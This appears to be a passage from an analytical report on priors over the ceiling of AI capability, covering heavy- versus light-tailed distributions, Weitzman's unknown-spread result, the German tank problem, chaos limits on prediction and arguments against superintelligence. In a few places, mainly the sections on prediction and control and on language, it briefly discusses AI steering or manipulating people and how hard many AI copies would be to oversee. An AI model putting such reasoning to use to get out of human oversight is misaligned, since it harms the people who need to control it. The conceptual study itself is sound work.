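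Simpler abilities vary much less. The psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with natural units, including running, and often found ratios of only two or three. Both results can hold if output depends on several abilities multiplied together. Five independent factors that each vary by a factor of 2.5 make output vary nearly a hundredfold. In a programming example from Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, takes four times as long overall.

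Skewed output doesn't prove that ability is skewed, though, because luck, funding and co-authors also affect publication counts, and inheritance and market size affect incomes. The distribution of ability among people isn't a prior over the ceiling either, since it describes differences between very similar brains and the ceiling depends on what other designs could do.

### Does "a hundred times smarter" mean anything?

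The multiples used so far may be meaningless. Saying that one thing is a hundred times another requires a scale with a true zero and a unit, and none of the usual measures of intelligence clearly has both. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* states that no general measure is meaningful across the space of possible minds. If "a hundred times smarter" is meaningless, then neither a light-tailed nor a heavy-tailed prior can give a meaningful probability that the ceiling is a hundred times the human level.

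The objection succeeds against multiples of intelligence itself. The best reply is to drop them and state the prior on the scale people use to measure the consequences. For scientific progress, X could be the amount of research that the best physically possible system would do in a year, divided by the amount that the best human team would do in a year with the same laboratories. A value of 100 then means that the system does in one year what would take the team a century. For a conflict, the natural scale is the chance of winning.

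Whether a far tail matters also depends on the scale. In a contest, raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.99% makes little difference to either side, so it matters mainly whether the ceiling lies above roughly 99%, and hardly matters how far above. In research, a thousandfold speed-up could bring far more benefit than a hundredfold one, so the shape of the tail remains important.

The reply has two drawbacks. First, Second Thoughts could not determine whether a superintelligent AI's productivity advantage in AI research would be closer to a factor of three or a factor of a thousand, because routine work and the time needed for experiments might limit the gain. A prior over research output has to include this uncertainty, which a prior over intelligence could leave out. Second, some discoveries might be beyond the human team however long it worked, and the ratio would then be infinite,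 as with time horizons. Research scales are therefore most useful for work that people could eventually do themselves.

### Capability with many dimensions

This report has so far treated capability as one number, which is a fair approximation for existing models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with other measures across 20 models. Rank correlations ranged from 0.75 for ratings based on people's votes to 0.97 for tests of science and coding. But models with similar designs can improve together without having the same ceiling in every ability.

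*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales, each based on the share of the world's population that could succeed at a task. It finds that current AI ranks higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other dimensions. These scales make different abilities comparable, but like IQ, they can't measure ability beyond the point where no human succeeds.

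When capability has several dimensions, the probability of a consequence depends on how the abilities combine and whether their ceilings are correlated, as well as on the tail of each separate prior. Suppose a consequence requires ability above a hundred times the human level, on a suitable scale, and each of three abilities has a 1% chance of a ceiling that high. If the ceilings are independent, the probability that they allow the consequence is about 3% if any one of the abilities is enough, and one in a million if all three are needed. If the ceilings always rise and fall together, the probability is 1% in both cases.

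We can still measure capability by its consequences here, because for any one consequence we can ask whether some physically possible combination of abilities would be enough. But each consequence then has its own prior, and these priors don't all derive from a single prior over "the ceiling". Superintelligence, which requires a large lead in virtually all cognitive domains, resembles the case that needs all three abilities. Loss of human control might require a large lead in only a few domains, such as hacking and persuasion, so a person can consistently think that the ceiling is much more likely to allow loss of control than superintelligence.

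## Does not knowing the ceiling call for a heavy-tailed prior?

Not knowing the ceiling can lead to a heavy-tailed prior, but only if the ignorance takes a particular form. Three calculations show this. Each starts with a distribution that has a light tail, or no tail at all, and then treats its spread, its maximum or its formula as unknown.

### Unknown spread

Suppose a careful forecaster knows that a quantity is normally distributed and knows its mean, but has to estimate its standard deviation, s, from a few past observations. If those observations lie close together, s may be small, or it may be large and they are close by chance. The forecaster therefore averages over all possible values of s, weighting each by its probability given the observations. Large values of s get little weight, but they account for almost all the probability of an extreme result, because small values make one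 practically impossible.

Weitzman worked out this average. He gave s a prior density proportional to 1/s^k and assumed n independent observations, whose average squared distance from the known mean μ is v. The likelihood of the observations is then proportional to s^(−n) exp(−nv/2s²). Multiplying the prior by this likelihood and by the normal density of a new value y, and then integrating over s, gives

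f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + k)/2).

This is a Student t distribution. Its exponent corresponds to n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, although Weitzman's text gives n + k. Far from the mean, the probability of a more extreme value falls only as a power of the distance, as it does in a Pareto distribution.

With k = 1, a common choice, four observations give four degrees of freedom. The table shows the chance that the next value lies more than five or ten estimated standard deviations (√v) above the mean.

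| Standard deviation | Beyond 5 units | Beyond 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 4 observations | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Estimated from 100 observations | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Known exactly | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

With a hundred observations, the chance of exceeding five units is about four times what it would be under a normal distribution, but the chance of exceeding ten units is still more than six million times as high.

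Weitzman showed that almost any starting distribution, not just a normal one, acquires a power-law tail in this way, including one that is strictly bounded for each value of s. He used this result to derive his "dismal theorem" about the cost of catastrophes, but the tail result does not depend on the theorem.

Applying this to AI requires comparable cases, such as the margins by which machines eventually outperformed nature at other tasks. Suppose there were four such margins, with a known mean of one order of magnitude and an estimated standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the ceiling of AI capability is a fifth case of the same kind, a ceiling above a million times the best human level is more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a ceiling that high is about 0.4%, compared with 3 in 10 million if the standard deviation were known. These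 figures ignore the part of the curve that falls below the human level. Because the power law here applies to orders of magnitude, the tail in multiples of the human level is heavier than that of any Pareto distribution.

The weak point is the prior for s. A density proportional to 1/s^k is a power law, so the calculation produces a heavy tail partly because the prior already has one. Weitzman acknowledged that his main result could fail if the prior fell faster than any power of s. For example, if the variance s² has an exponential distribution, averaging over s gives a distribution with an exponential tail, which is light.

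Weitzman defends 1/s^k as the only form that stays the same when the unit of measurement changes. Someone who has no idea how large the spread might be has good reason to want that property. But someone who is confident that the spread is below two orders of magnitude can reasonably reject a prior that ignores this.

### Unknown maximum

In the German tank problem, an analyst estimates how many tanks the enemy has from the serial numbers on a few captured ones. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) explains how to assign a probability to each possible total. The method assumes that the captured tanks are a random sample.

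The ceiling of AI capability can be treated as a maximum of the same sort. Suppose n values are drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, and the largest is m. A maximum below m is impossible. For any θ above m, the likelihood of the draws is proportional to 1/θ^n, because a wider range makes each particular value less likely. If the prior density is proportional to 1/θ, the posterior density is proportional to 1/θ^(n+1), and for any t above m

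P(θ > t) = (m/t)^n.

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of n. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (Asai, 2023) explains that the Pareto is the conjugate prior for this kind of problem, which means that a Pareto prior is still a Pareto distribution after it is updated on the data.

Let θ be the ceiling and let m = 1 be the best human level. If humanity counts as a single draw, P(θ > t) = 1/t. This is the Pareto prior with α = 1 from the earlier examples, which gives a 1% chance that the ceiling is more than a hundred times the best human level. The prior was only an illustration there, but here it follows from definite assumptions.

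If each person counts as a separate draw, the conclusion reverses, and humans would almost certainly be at the ceiling already. With a billion draws, the chance that the ceiling exceeds the best human level by more than one part in a hundred million is about 1 in 22,000.

So the conclusion depends on whether humans count as random draws from the possible minds. If the analyst captured a thousand tanks from a single convoy, all with consecutive serial numbers, treating them as a thousand independent draws would imply that the highest number in the convoy is almost the highest in the army. But the analyst would learn little more from the convoy than from one tank. Humans resemble the convoy, because they have very similar brains and evolution did not pick those brains at random from the physically possible ones. This makes the effective number of draws much closer to one than to a billion.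 Small differences in that number still matter, because two effective draws would lower the chance of a hundredfold ceiling from 1% to 0.01%, and three would lower it to one in a million.

Even with one draw, the answer depends on assuming the draw is uniform. Suppose most possible minds are near the bottom of the range, so the chance of drawing one below x is √(x/θ). The single draw then counts as half a draw, and the chance of a hundredfold ceiling rises to 10%.

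The choice of scale matters even more. Suppose the best human is five orders of magnitude above some simple animal, and that this position is a uniform draw, in orders of magnitude, from the range between the animal and the ceiling. There is then an even chance that the ceiling is more than ten orders of magnitude above the animal, and so more than 100,000 times above the best human. If the draw is uniform in multiples instead, that chance is only one in 100,000.

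As with the unknown spread, the heavy tail comes from the prior. The prior 1/θ has a tail so heavy that its total weight is infinite, and the draws only make that tail thinner. A light-tailed prior over θ would give a light-tailed posterior after any number of draws.

### Unknown formula

Somebody can have good reasons to prefer a light-tailed formula and still admit that they might be wrong. Suppose they are 99% sure of the exponential prior that gives a ceiling above ten times the human level a 10% chance, and leave 1% for the Pareto prior with α = 1. Then

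P(X > 100) = 0.99 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

Someone who is 99% sure of the exponential prior and gives the Pareto prior the remaining 1% gets a probability of one in 10,000 for a hundredfold ceiling. That is ten million times what the exponential prior alone gives, and nearly all of it comes from the Pareto prior. To add no more than 10⁻¹¹ to the total, the Pareto prior can have a weight of at most one in a billion. If the weights are reversed, so that the Pareto prior gets 99% and the exponential 1%, the probability only falls from the Pareto prior's 1% to 0.99%.

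Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general argument behind this calculation. When an expert report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, that figure is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe (not the ceiling, for the moment) and A for the soundness of the argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

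Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is flawed. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

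Serious mistakes also occur when the stakes are high. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught either error, because the first was in the model and the second was in the underlying theory.

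The argument applies most strongly to extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that when a calculated risk is this low, the calculation is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The same is true of the 4 × 10⁻⁷³ probability of a hundredfold ceiling under the half-normal prior.

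One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when the calculated probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so no risk could ever be dismissed. They answer that adding independent arguments can greatly reduce the remaining doubt, because they would all have to be flawed to fail together.

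They also accept that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. People run lotteries successfully, which requires knowing probabilities below one in a million. But people design lotteries so that the odds are easy to calculate, and nobody has identified a mechanism that would give the ceiling of AI capability an exponential distribution.

I find no comparable escape for very small tail probabilities, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the alternative formula.

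If the same 1% of the mixture goes to the lognormal instead of the Pareto, the chance of a hundredfold ceiling falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If it goes to a second exponential, twice as wide as the first, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the mixture's tail stays light. Doubt about the formula therefore produces a heavy tail only if some of the weight goes to heavy-tailed alternatives.

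A surprise can also shift the weights quickly. If somebody proved that the ceiling exceeds thirty times the human level, the weight on the Pareto prior would rise from 1% to 36%. If they proved that it exceeds fifty times, the weight would rise to 98%, and the chance of a ceiling above a hundred times would then be about 49%. Someone certain of the exponential prior would put that chance at about 3 in a million after the same proof.

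Uncertainty about the tail index α has a similar effect. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The chance of a hundredfold ceiling is then the average of 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%, whereas using the average value, α = 1, gives 1%. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (2016) finds that, for the bounded power laws used to study violence, uncertainty about α is also more likely to raise the true mean than to lower it.

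### Does ignorance favour any formula?

The principle of maximum entropy, developed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. A distribution's entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how much uncertainty it leaves about the outcome, so this choice assumes as little as possible.

Suppose the only thing known about X is the average of some function g(X). Maximising the entropy gives

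p(x) ∝ exp(−λ g(x)),

with λ chosen to match the known average. If g(x) = x, the mean is known and the distribution is exponential. If g(x) = ln x, the mean logarithm is known, and since exp(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ), the distribution is a power law. Frank (2009), in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, uses this approach to explain why a few distributions turn up so often in biology, and adds that knowing both the mean and the variance leads to the normal distribution.

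The principle of maximum entropy supports light and heavy tails equally well. Each prior suits somebody who knows only one particular average of the ceiling, and nobody knows either average. For the exponential prior, that average is the mean, at 4.9 times the best human level. For the Pareto prior with α = 1, it is the geometric mean (the mean logarithm converted back into a multiple), at 2.7 times that level.

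Knowing only the range of possible ceilings doesn't settle how heavy the prior's tail should be. *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy* (Visser, 2012) notes that a finite maximum allows power laws with any exponent, including zero, which gives the uniform distribution. If someone knows only that the ceiling lies between one and a million times the human level, maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution and a 99.99% chance that the ceiling is more than a hundred times the human level. If they apply maximum entropy to the ceiling's order of magnitude instead, the chance is 67%. Visser warns that a very general version of the method can fit almost anything, so it has almost no predictive power.

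A prior meant to express ignorance can also have implausible consequences. In a forecast of when artificial general intelligence might arrive, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy first tried Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. The rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also implied that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which Open Philanthropy rejected as too high. It then used comparable technologies to choose a lower starting chance and combined several models, which brought its central estimate of the chance by 2036 down to about 8%.

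Maximum entropy therefore defeats the claim that ignorance alone requires a heavy tail. But it doesn't rescue the exponential prior, which requires the mean to be known exactly. Suppose somebody instead estimates the mean from n comparable cases, using a prior for the unknown mean that doesn't depend on the unit. If the excesses over the human level in those cases add up to S, then

P(X − 1 > x) = (S/(S + x))^n,

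which has a power-law tail. With four cases whose average excess is 3.9, the same as in the exponential prior, the chance of a hundredfold ceiling is about 3 in 10,000. Treating 3.9 as the known mean gives 10⁻¹¹.

Visser shows that if both the mean and the mean logarithm are known, the result is a power law with an exponential cut-off. The tail is technically light, but the cut-off may be very far out. If the geometric mean is 2.7 times the human level and the mean is 10 times, the cut-off is at around 40,000 times the human level, and the chance of a hundredfold ceiling is still about 1%.

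### Does a physical bound make the tail light?

Physics sets some maximum on AI capability, so no correct prior over the ceiling can have a tail that continues forever. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) studied other quantities that have a maximum. For example, the number of people killed in a war appears to follow a power law, but it can't exceed the world's population. Taleb and Cirillo point out that when the maximum is very high, the bounded tail is almost indistinguishable from an unbounded one until values approach the maximum.

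Their method converts each bounded value Y into an unbounded value Z:

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lowest possible value. With L = 1 and H = 1,000,000, a value of 100 hardly changes, whereas 500,000 becomes about 693,000 and values closer to H are stretched without limit. Statisticians can then fit a power law to Z and convert the results back. If Z follows the Pareto prior with α = 1, the chance that Y exceeds 100 is still 1%.

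The bound affects the mean. The unbounded Pareto prior with α = 1 has an infinite mean, but every bounded quantity has a finite one, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) warns that data from a bounded quantity can mislead people into thinking its mean is infinite. Cutting the Pareto prior off at a thousand times the human level gives a mean ceiling of 6.9 times that level. Cutting it off at a million times gives 13.8, and at a billion times gives 20.7. The median stays at about twice the human level each time. Anyone who reasons from the mean ceiling therefore needs to know roughly where the bound is, even if it is far beyond any level they expect AI to reach.

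A bound has much less effect on the probability of passing a particular threshold. As with the cut-offs considered earlier, it hardly changes that probability unless it lies close to the threshold, and nobody has shown that physics sets a limit so near the human level.

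## What are the arguments for treating superintelligence as improbable, and do they hold?

In the 2015 exchange, the commenter who favored a light tail granted that the human level is probably not the upper bound on intelligence, but saw no particular reason to put the bound enormously higher. The commenter argued that the predictability of the world limits what intelligence can achieve, that every algorithm has a limit to its efficiency, and that physics limits hardware. More extreme scenarios should therefore get less probability, and the commenter thought a light-tailed distribution was a reasonable way to assign it.

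The last step doesn't follow. More extreme scenarios also get less probability under the heavy-tailed Pareto prior, and the existence of limits doesn't show that the probability falls fast enough to make the tail light.

The person who replied thought the commenter was assuming that humans are about halfway between the least and the greatest possible intelligence. That might be reasonable for somebody who knew only that humans exist. But we also know that evolution, which has plenty of time but no engineering insight, produced human abilities from those of chimpanzee-like ancestors in about 250,000 generations. On this view, the claim that humans are near the maximum is the one that needs strong evidence. Somebody in 1850 would have had just as little reason to think the fastest possible flying machine was only ten times as fast as the fastest bird.

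The comparison with birds benefits from hindsight. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into mechanical work, and no engine can exceed 100%, so a forecaster in 1850 should have concluded that engines could become at most about four times as efficient as muscle. The best that nature has produced is far from the physical limit on some measures and fairly close on others.

The point about evolution is still a good reason to doubt that humans are at the top. But it only takes probability away from ceilings just above the human level, and doesn't show how to divide that probability among the higher ones. Someone with the earlier exponential prior could rule out every ceiling below twice the human level and still give a hundredfold ceiling a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. The reply therefore supports a higher median, but neither it nor the commenter's argument establishes whether the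 tail is heavy or light.

### Prediction and control

The commenter's first ground, the limited predictability of the world, has the most developed argument behind it. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts set it out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), using the theory of chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε and doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after

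t = d log₂(E/ε)

days, and the forecast is useless from then on. Suppose that errors double daily and start at a thousandth of the tolerable size. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds twenty.

Weather is the standard example of how chaos limits prediction. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments can keep forecasts useful for somewhat longer, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the atomic scale, and chaos can amplify even that error until it affects large objects.

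In forecasting, a known mechanism does produce a light tail. Suppose that the best attainable precision, as a multiple of today's, has a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Each extra day of forecasting requires twice the precision, so the number of extra days has an exponential distribution. The chance of more than ten extra days is about 0.1%, and the chance of more than twenty is about one in a million. The uncertainty principle also limits precision, which puts a finite upper bound on the number of extra days.

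The same reasoning may apply to people. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, although Heninger and Johnson say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. If it does, even an extremely intelligent system could not predict how a person would respond in some situations, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

Readers of the post objected that intelligence involves acting on the world as well as predicting it. People cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A skilled pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but can keep the ball where the next shot is manageable. An AI system could likewise look for plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

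Suppose again that errors double daily. If nobody intervenes, a deviation of 1% grows to 100% in less than seven days. But a controller who brings it back to 1% every day keeps it from exceeding 2%, and needs to predict only one day ahead. Sensitivity to small disturbances also helps the controller, because small corrections can have large effects.

This reply has limits, because steering works best where the system can keep observing and acting, and where nobody is working against it. One reader pointed out that the controller has to keep intervening, so somebody on a nature retreat might escape an AI system's influence. Another noted that much less intelligent opponents can cancel a small nudge if they react faster, and can make themselves hard to predict by basing decisions on random numbers.

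Heninger and Johnson accept that there is undoubtedly ample room to outperform humans at many tasks. One reader imagined an AI that matched ten trillion unusually capable people working together at a hundred times human speed. It couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would still be enormously more capable than any existing organisation. The chaos argument thus supports a finite bound and a light tail for how far ahead anyone can predict, but not for capability in general.

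### Tasks that people already do nearly as well as possible

When a forecaster can't influence an outcome, such as an election, limited predictability restricts how well they can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, randomness in the events makes some errors unavoidable, and they believe people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't assign probabilities to their view or claim that AI progress will stop.

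*AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. On forecasting, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that several people claim to have beaten prediction markets with AI systems. One also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, which could be luck.

But AI could overtake the best human forecasters and then improve very little, so overtaking them wouldn't show that much more improvement is possible. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers how much further AI could go. The case for a plateau comes from a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets had only about 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games and about 6% less for films' box-office takings. If markets that pool many people's knowledge can barely improve on a simple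 formula, perhaps little of the remaining error is avoidable.

Sport is unusually hard to predict, though, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain. In the football data, the markets beat a guess of 50% for every game by 0.04 points of Brier score, a measure of squared error. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat such a guess by 0.13 points, about three times the improvement that the football result would suggest was possible.

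To estimate the limit, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. It then makes three rough comparisons:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it reaches about 56.
- If AI improves on the best team by as much as that team improved on earlier professionals, it reaches about 65.
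- If top forecasters are as far from the limit as top chess players are, AI reaches about 85. Chess programs can now give the best humans an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still win, which the calculation rounds up to three.

Suppose a market puts an event at 50% and the event then happens. On average, forecasters with these three scores would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. The author calls some of the underlying arithmetic guesswork, but still gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond top human forecasters.

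A low ceiling on forecasting accuracy doesn't imply an equally low ceiling on what somebody can do with the forecasts. Even an improvement from 50% to 62% can bring large gains when it is used repeatedly. Suppose somebody can bet at even odds on a series of independent events that each have a 62% chance, without moving the price. To maximise long-run growth, they would stake 24% of their money each time, and after a hundred bets they would typically have about eighteen times what they started with. With a 54% chance, the best stake is 8% and the typical result is about 1.4 times the original sum.

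Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a low median for particular tasks, measured by accuracy. It could also make superintelligence less likely by definition, if the word means greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains. Nothing can greatly exceed a competent human at noughts and crosses. If many important domains are similar, no system can meet that definition, however good it is at designing weapons or writing software.

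Narayanan and Kapoor also reject intelligence as the property to examine and focus instead on power, the ability to modify one's environment. They compare AI with people who are using AI, which makes headroom hard to find by construction, since people can use each new system as it arrives. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their human experts only the technology of 2010. The comparison with AI-assisted people is sensible for asking who will hold power, provided that those people control the systems they use, but whether they would is part of the dispute.

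*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so self-improvement can't remove them. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued that AI affects employment slowly because companies must build products, reorganise work and comply with regulation. They acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. The danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. These arguments mainly concern the chance that a consequence follows once AI systems pass the threshold, which is the last factor in the product of probabilities given earlier. Someone could accept all of them and still have a heavy-tailed prior over the ceiling.

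### Limits on algorithms and hardware

The commenter also cited the limits of algorithms and hardware. *How Smart Are Humans?* develops the point about algorithms. Learning from data and planning are computational tasks, and each requires some minimum amount of resources, whatever the algorithm. The human brain might already be fairly close to the best possible trade-off for most of these tasks. If so, AI systems couldn't improve enormously by rewriting their own software, although they could still run faster and use more memory and data.

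How much the additional hardware would achieve depends on the task. Some search problems are believed to need work that grows exponentially with their size, at least in the worst case. If the work doubles with each added variable, a million times more computing power adds only about 20 variables to the largest problem that can be solved. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, the same increase allows a problem a thousand times larger. A Pareto prior with α = 1 over computing power becomes an exponential distribution over problem size in the first case, and a Pareto distribution with α = 2 in the second.

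Exponential difficulty, like chaos, provides a mechanism for a light tail. But it applies only to tasks that have no good shortcuts. People already do science, write software and negotiate treaties with brains that can't carry out exponentially large searches. They must be relying on approximations, and nobody has shown that these approximations are close to the best possible.

One reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* argued that human AI research, at least, is plainly far from optimal. A paper published in 2000 explained the advantages of ReLU, a simple function for the units of a neural network, but the field ignored it for about a decade, and ReLU became dominant only by 2015. The author answered that even an ideal system would miss things that look obvious afterwards, because finding the simplest explanation for a large body of data is computationally intractable and any system has to give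 most of the data only cursory attention. This is a good reason not to judge research by hindsight, but it doesn't show that the oversight was unavoidable.

*The Three AI Pills* suggests that hardware limits are many orders of magnitude away, because reversible computing could reduce heat enough for engineers to build processors in three dimensions instead of on flat chips. The limits on algorithms and hardware support only a finite bound on AI capability. A low median for that bound would require evidence that the human brain is nearly optimal, which *How Smart Are Humans?* treats as an open question.

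### Diminishing returns to research

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* concerns how hard it would be to approach a high ceiling. He doubts that self-improving AI systems would keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. A single slow step, such as building hardware or running experiments, can also delay the whole process even if the others speed up.

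Diminishing returns don't imply a low limit, however. If successive rounds of research improve a system by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. If the improvements are instead 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never reaches 2. The two series start with the same two numbers, and their third terms differ by only 1/12. Somebody who had watched the first few rounds would see diminishing returns in both cases and have little basis for deciding whether a limit was near.

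Research effort can also grow. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and the number of researchers doubles in the meantime, improvements keep arriving at the same pace. AI systems that do research could increase the effort much faster than training more people, but they would still have to wait for slow experiments. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which grows faster, the effective research effort or the difficulty.

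Thorstad's argument therefore applies mainly to the feasible level of capability and the level reached by a given date. Someone convinced by it should assign a lower probability to AI systems passing a threshold, given that the ceiling allows it, but keep roughly the same prior over the ceiling.

Diminishing returns can give the prior over the feasible level of capability a light tail as well as a low median. If capability grows with the logarithm of research effort, a Pareto prior over the effort that people and machines will eventually devote to AI becomes an exponential prior over capability. This is probably the best argument for the commenter's conclusion, but it depends on the scale used to measure capability, since an exponential tail in Elo points is a heavy tail in odds.

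### Language as a jump that cannot be repeated

*How Smart Are Humans?* questions the common argument that the range of possible intelligence must be wide because humans are so much more capable than other animals. Humans can build rockets and apes can't, but humans also have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and accumulate knowledge over generations. Perhaps humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and language accounts for most of the remaining difference in achievement. If acquiring language is a single step that a species either has or hasn't taken, AI can't repeat it to gain a comparable advantage over us, and the likely result would be AI "geniuses" rather than AI "gods".

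The evidence about people who grow up without language is weak. A girl known as Genie spent her first thirteen years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. Some researchers estimated that at age 14 she had a mental age between five and eight, but severe abuse and a lack of stimulation could also explain this. The author replied that the argument holds even if language doesn't make individuals more intelligent, as long as it gives them a large advantage. Comparing the achievements of humans and apes would then tell us little about their relative intelligence.

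Some readers doubted that language can be separated from intelligence. One asked whether a monkey that could communicate perfectly, but was otherwise unchanged, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, language explains less of the gap between humans and monkeys than the argument requires.

Others accepted that language was decisive and concluded that AI has more room to surpass humans. Speech is a slow and error-prone way to pass on knowledge. Training a student to match an exceptional expert takes years and often fails, whereas an AI system can be copied exactly, and merging what two systems have learned might become possible. One reader added that humans probably have a fairly primitive version of whatever made them dominant, because a more advanced version would have made them dominant earlier.

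The author agreed that copying and speed would give AI systems great power, but thought the source of that power mattered. People could forbid copies to communicate freely and still get useful work from each one, and could control a system's growth by controlling its memory and processors. Another reader answered that a group of AI systems far more capable than any human group is about as hard to oversee as a single brilliant system. It makes no difference to the ceiling whether the capability belongs to one system or to many copies.

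The earlier calculation that placed the best human at random between a simple animal and the ceiling, in orders of magnitude, shows what the language argument would change if it were sound. If the human is D orders of magnitude above the animal, then

P(X > x) = D/(D + log₁₀ x),

where X is the ceiling as a multiple of the best human level.

| How far the best human is above the animal | Median ceiling | P(X > 100) | P(X > 1,000,000) |
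|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 times | 100,000 times the human level | 71% | 45% |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times the human level | 8% | 3% |

Reducing the gap between humans and animals lowers the median ceiling from 100,000 times the human level to 1.5 times. But it leaves an 8% chance of a ceiling at least 100 times the human level, which is eight times the chance under the Pareto prior with α = 1. The language argument therefore supports a low median but not a light tail, because it only weakens one piece of evidence that the range of possible intelligence is wide.

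### An argument from finding ourselves human

A stranger argument starts from the fact that we are human. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) builds on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which each person should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. Suppose two kinds of galaxy are equally common, and one averages a thousand inhabited planets while the other averages one. Someone who doesn't know which kind they live in should be about 99.9% confident that it is the first.

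Animals pose a problem for this argument because they vastly outnumber people, so a random conscious being would probably not be human. Pereira responds by weighting each moment of experience by the amount of consciousness it contains. A human mind then counts for more than a mouse's, and being human might be fairly typical. The rest of the argument has three premises: if we create one superintelligence, many will follow; if there are many, most of the conscious experience in all of time will be theirs; and we should expect to be typical, so most experience probably won't be theirs. He concludes that we will probably not create superintelligence, which he defines by Chalmers's demanding standard as intelligence that is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

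Taken at face value, the argument makes superintelligence far less probable. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligences will exist, and that if they do, they will have 999 times as much experience as all human-like minds combined. The probability of finding oneself human is one in a thousand if superintelligences will exist, and close to certainty if they won't. Updating on being human therefore lowers the chance that they will exist from 50% to about 0.1%.

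Pereira himself says that nothing in the paper shows that we definitely won't create superintelligence. The argument suggests only that there might be some obstacle, which he doesn't identify. He also considers how the premises could fail. Future computers might mostly run simulations full of human-like minds, though he thinks limited computing power makes this unlikely to be enough to make humans typical. Digital computers might also not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued, in which case humans would be typical no matter how many computers there were. Pereira rejects Searle's argument, but whether digital computers can be conscious remains an open question.

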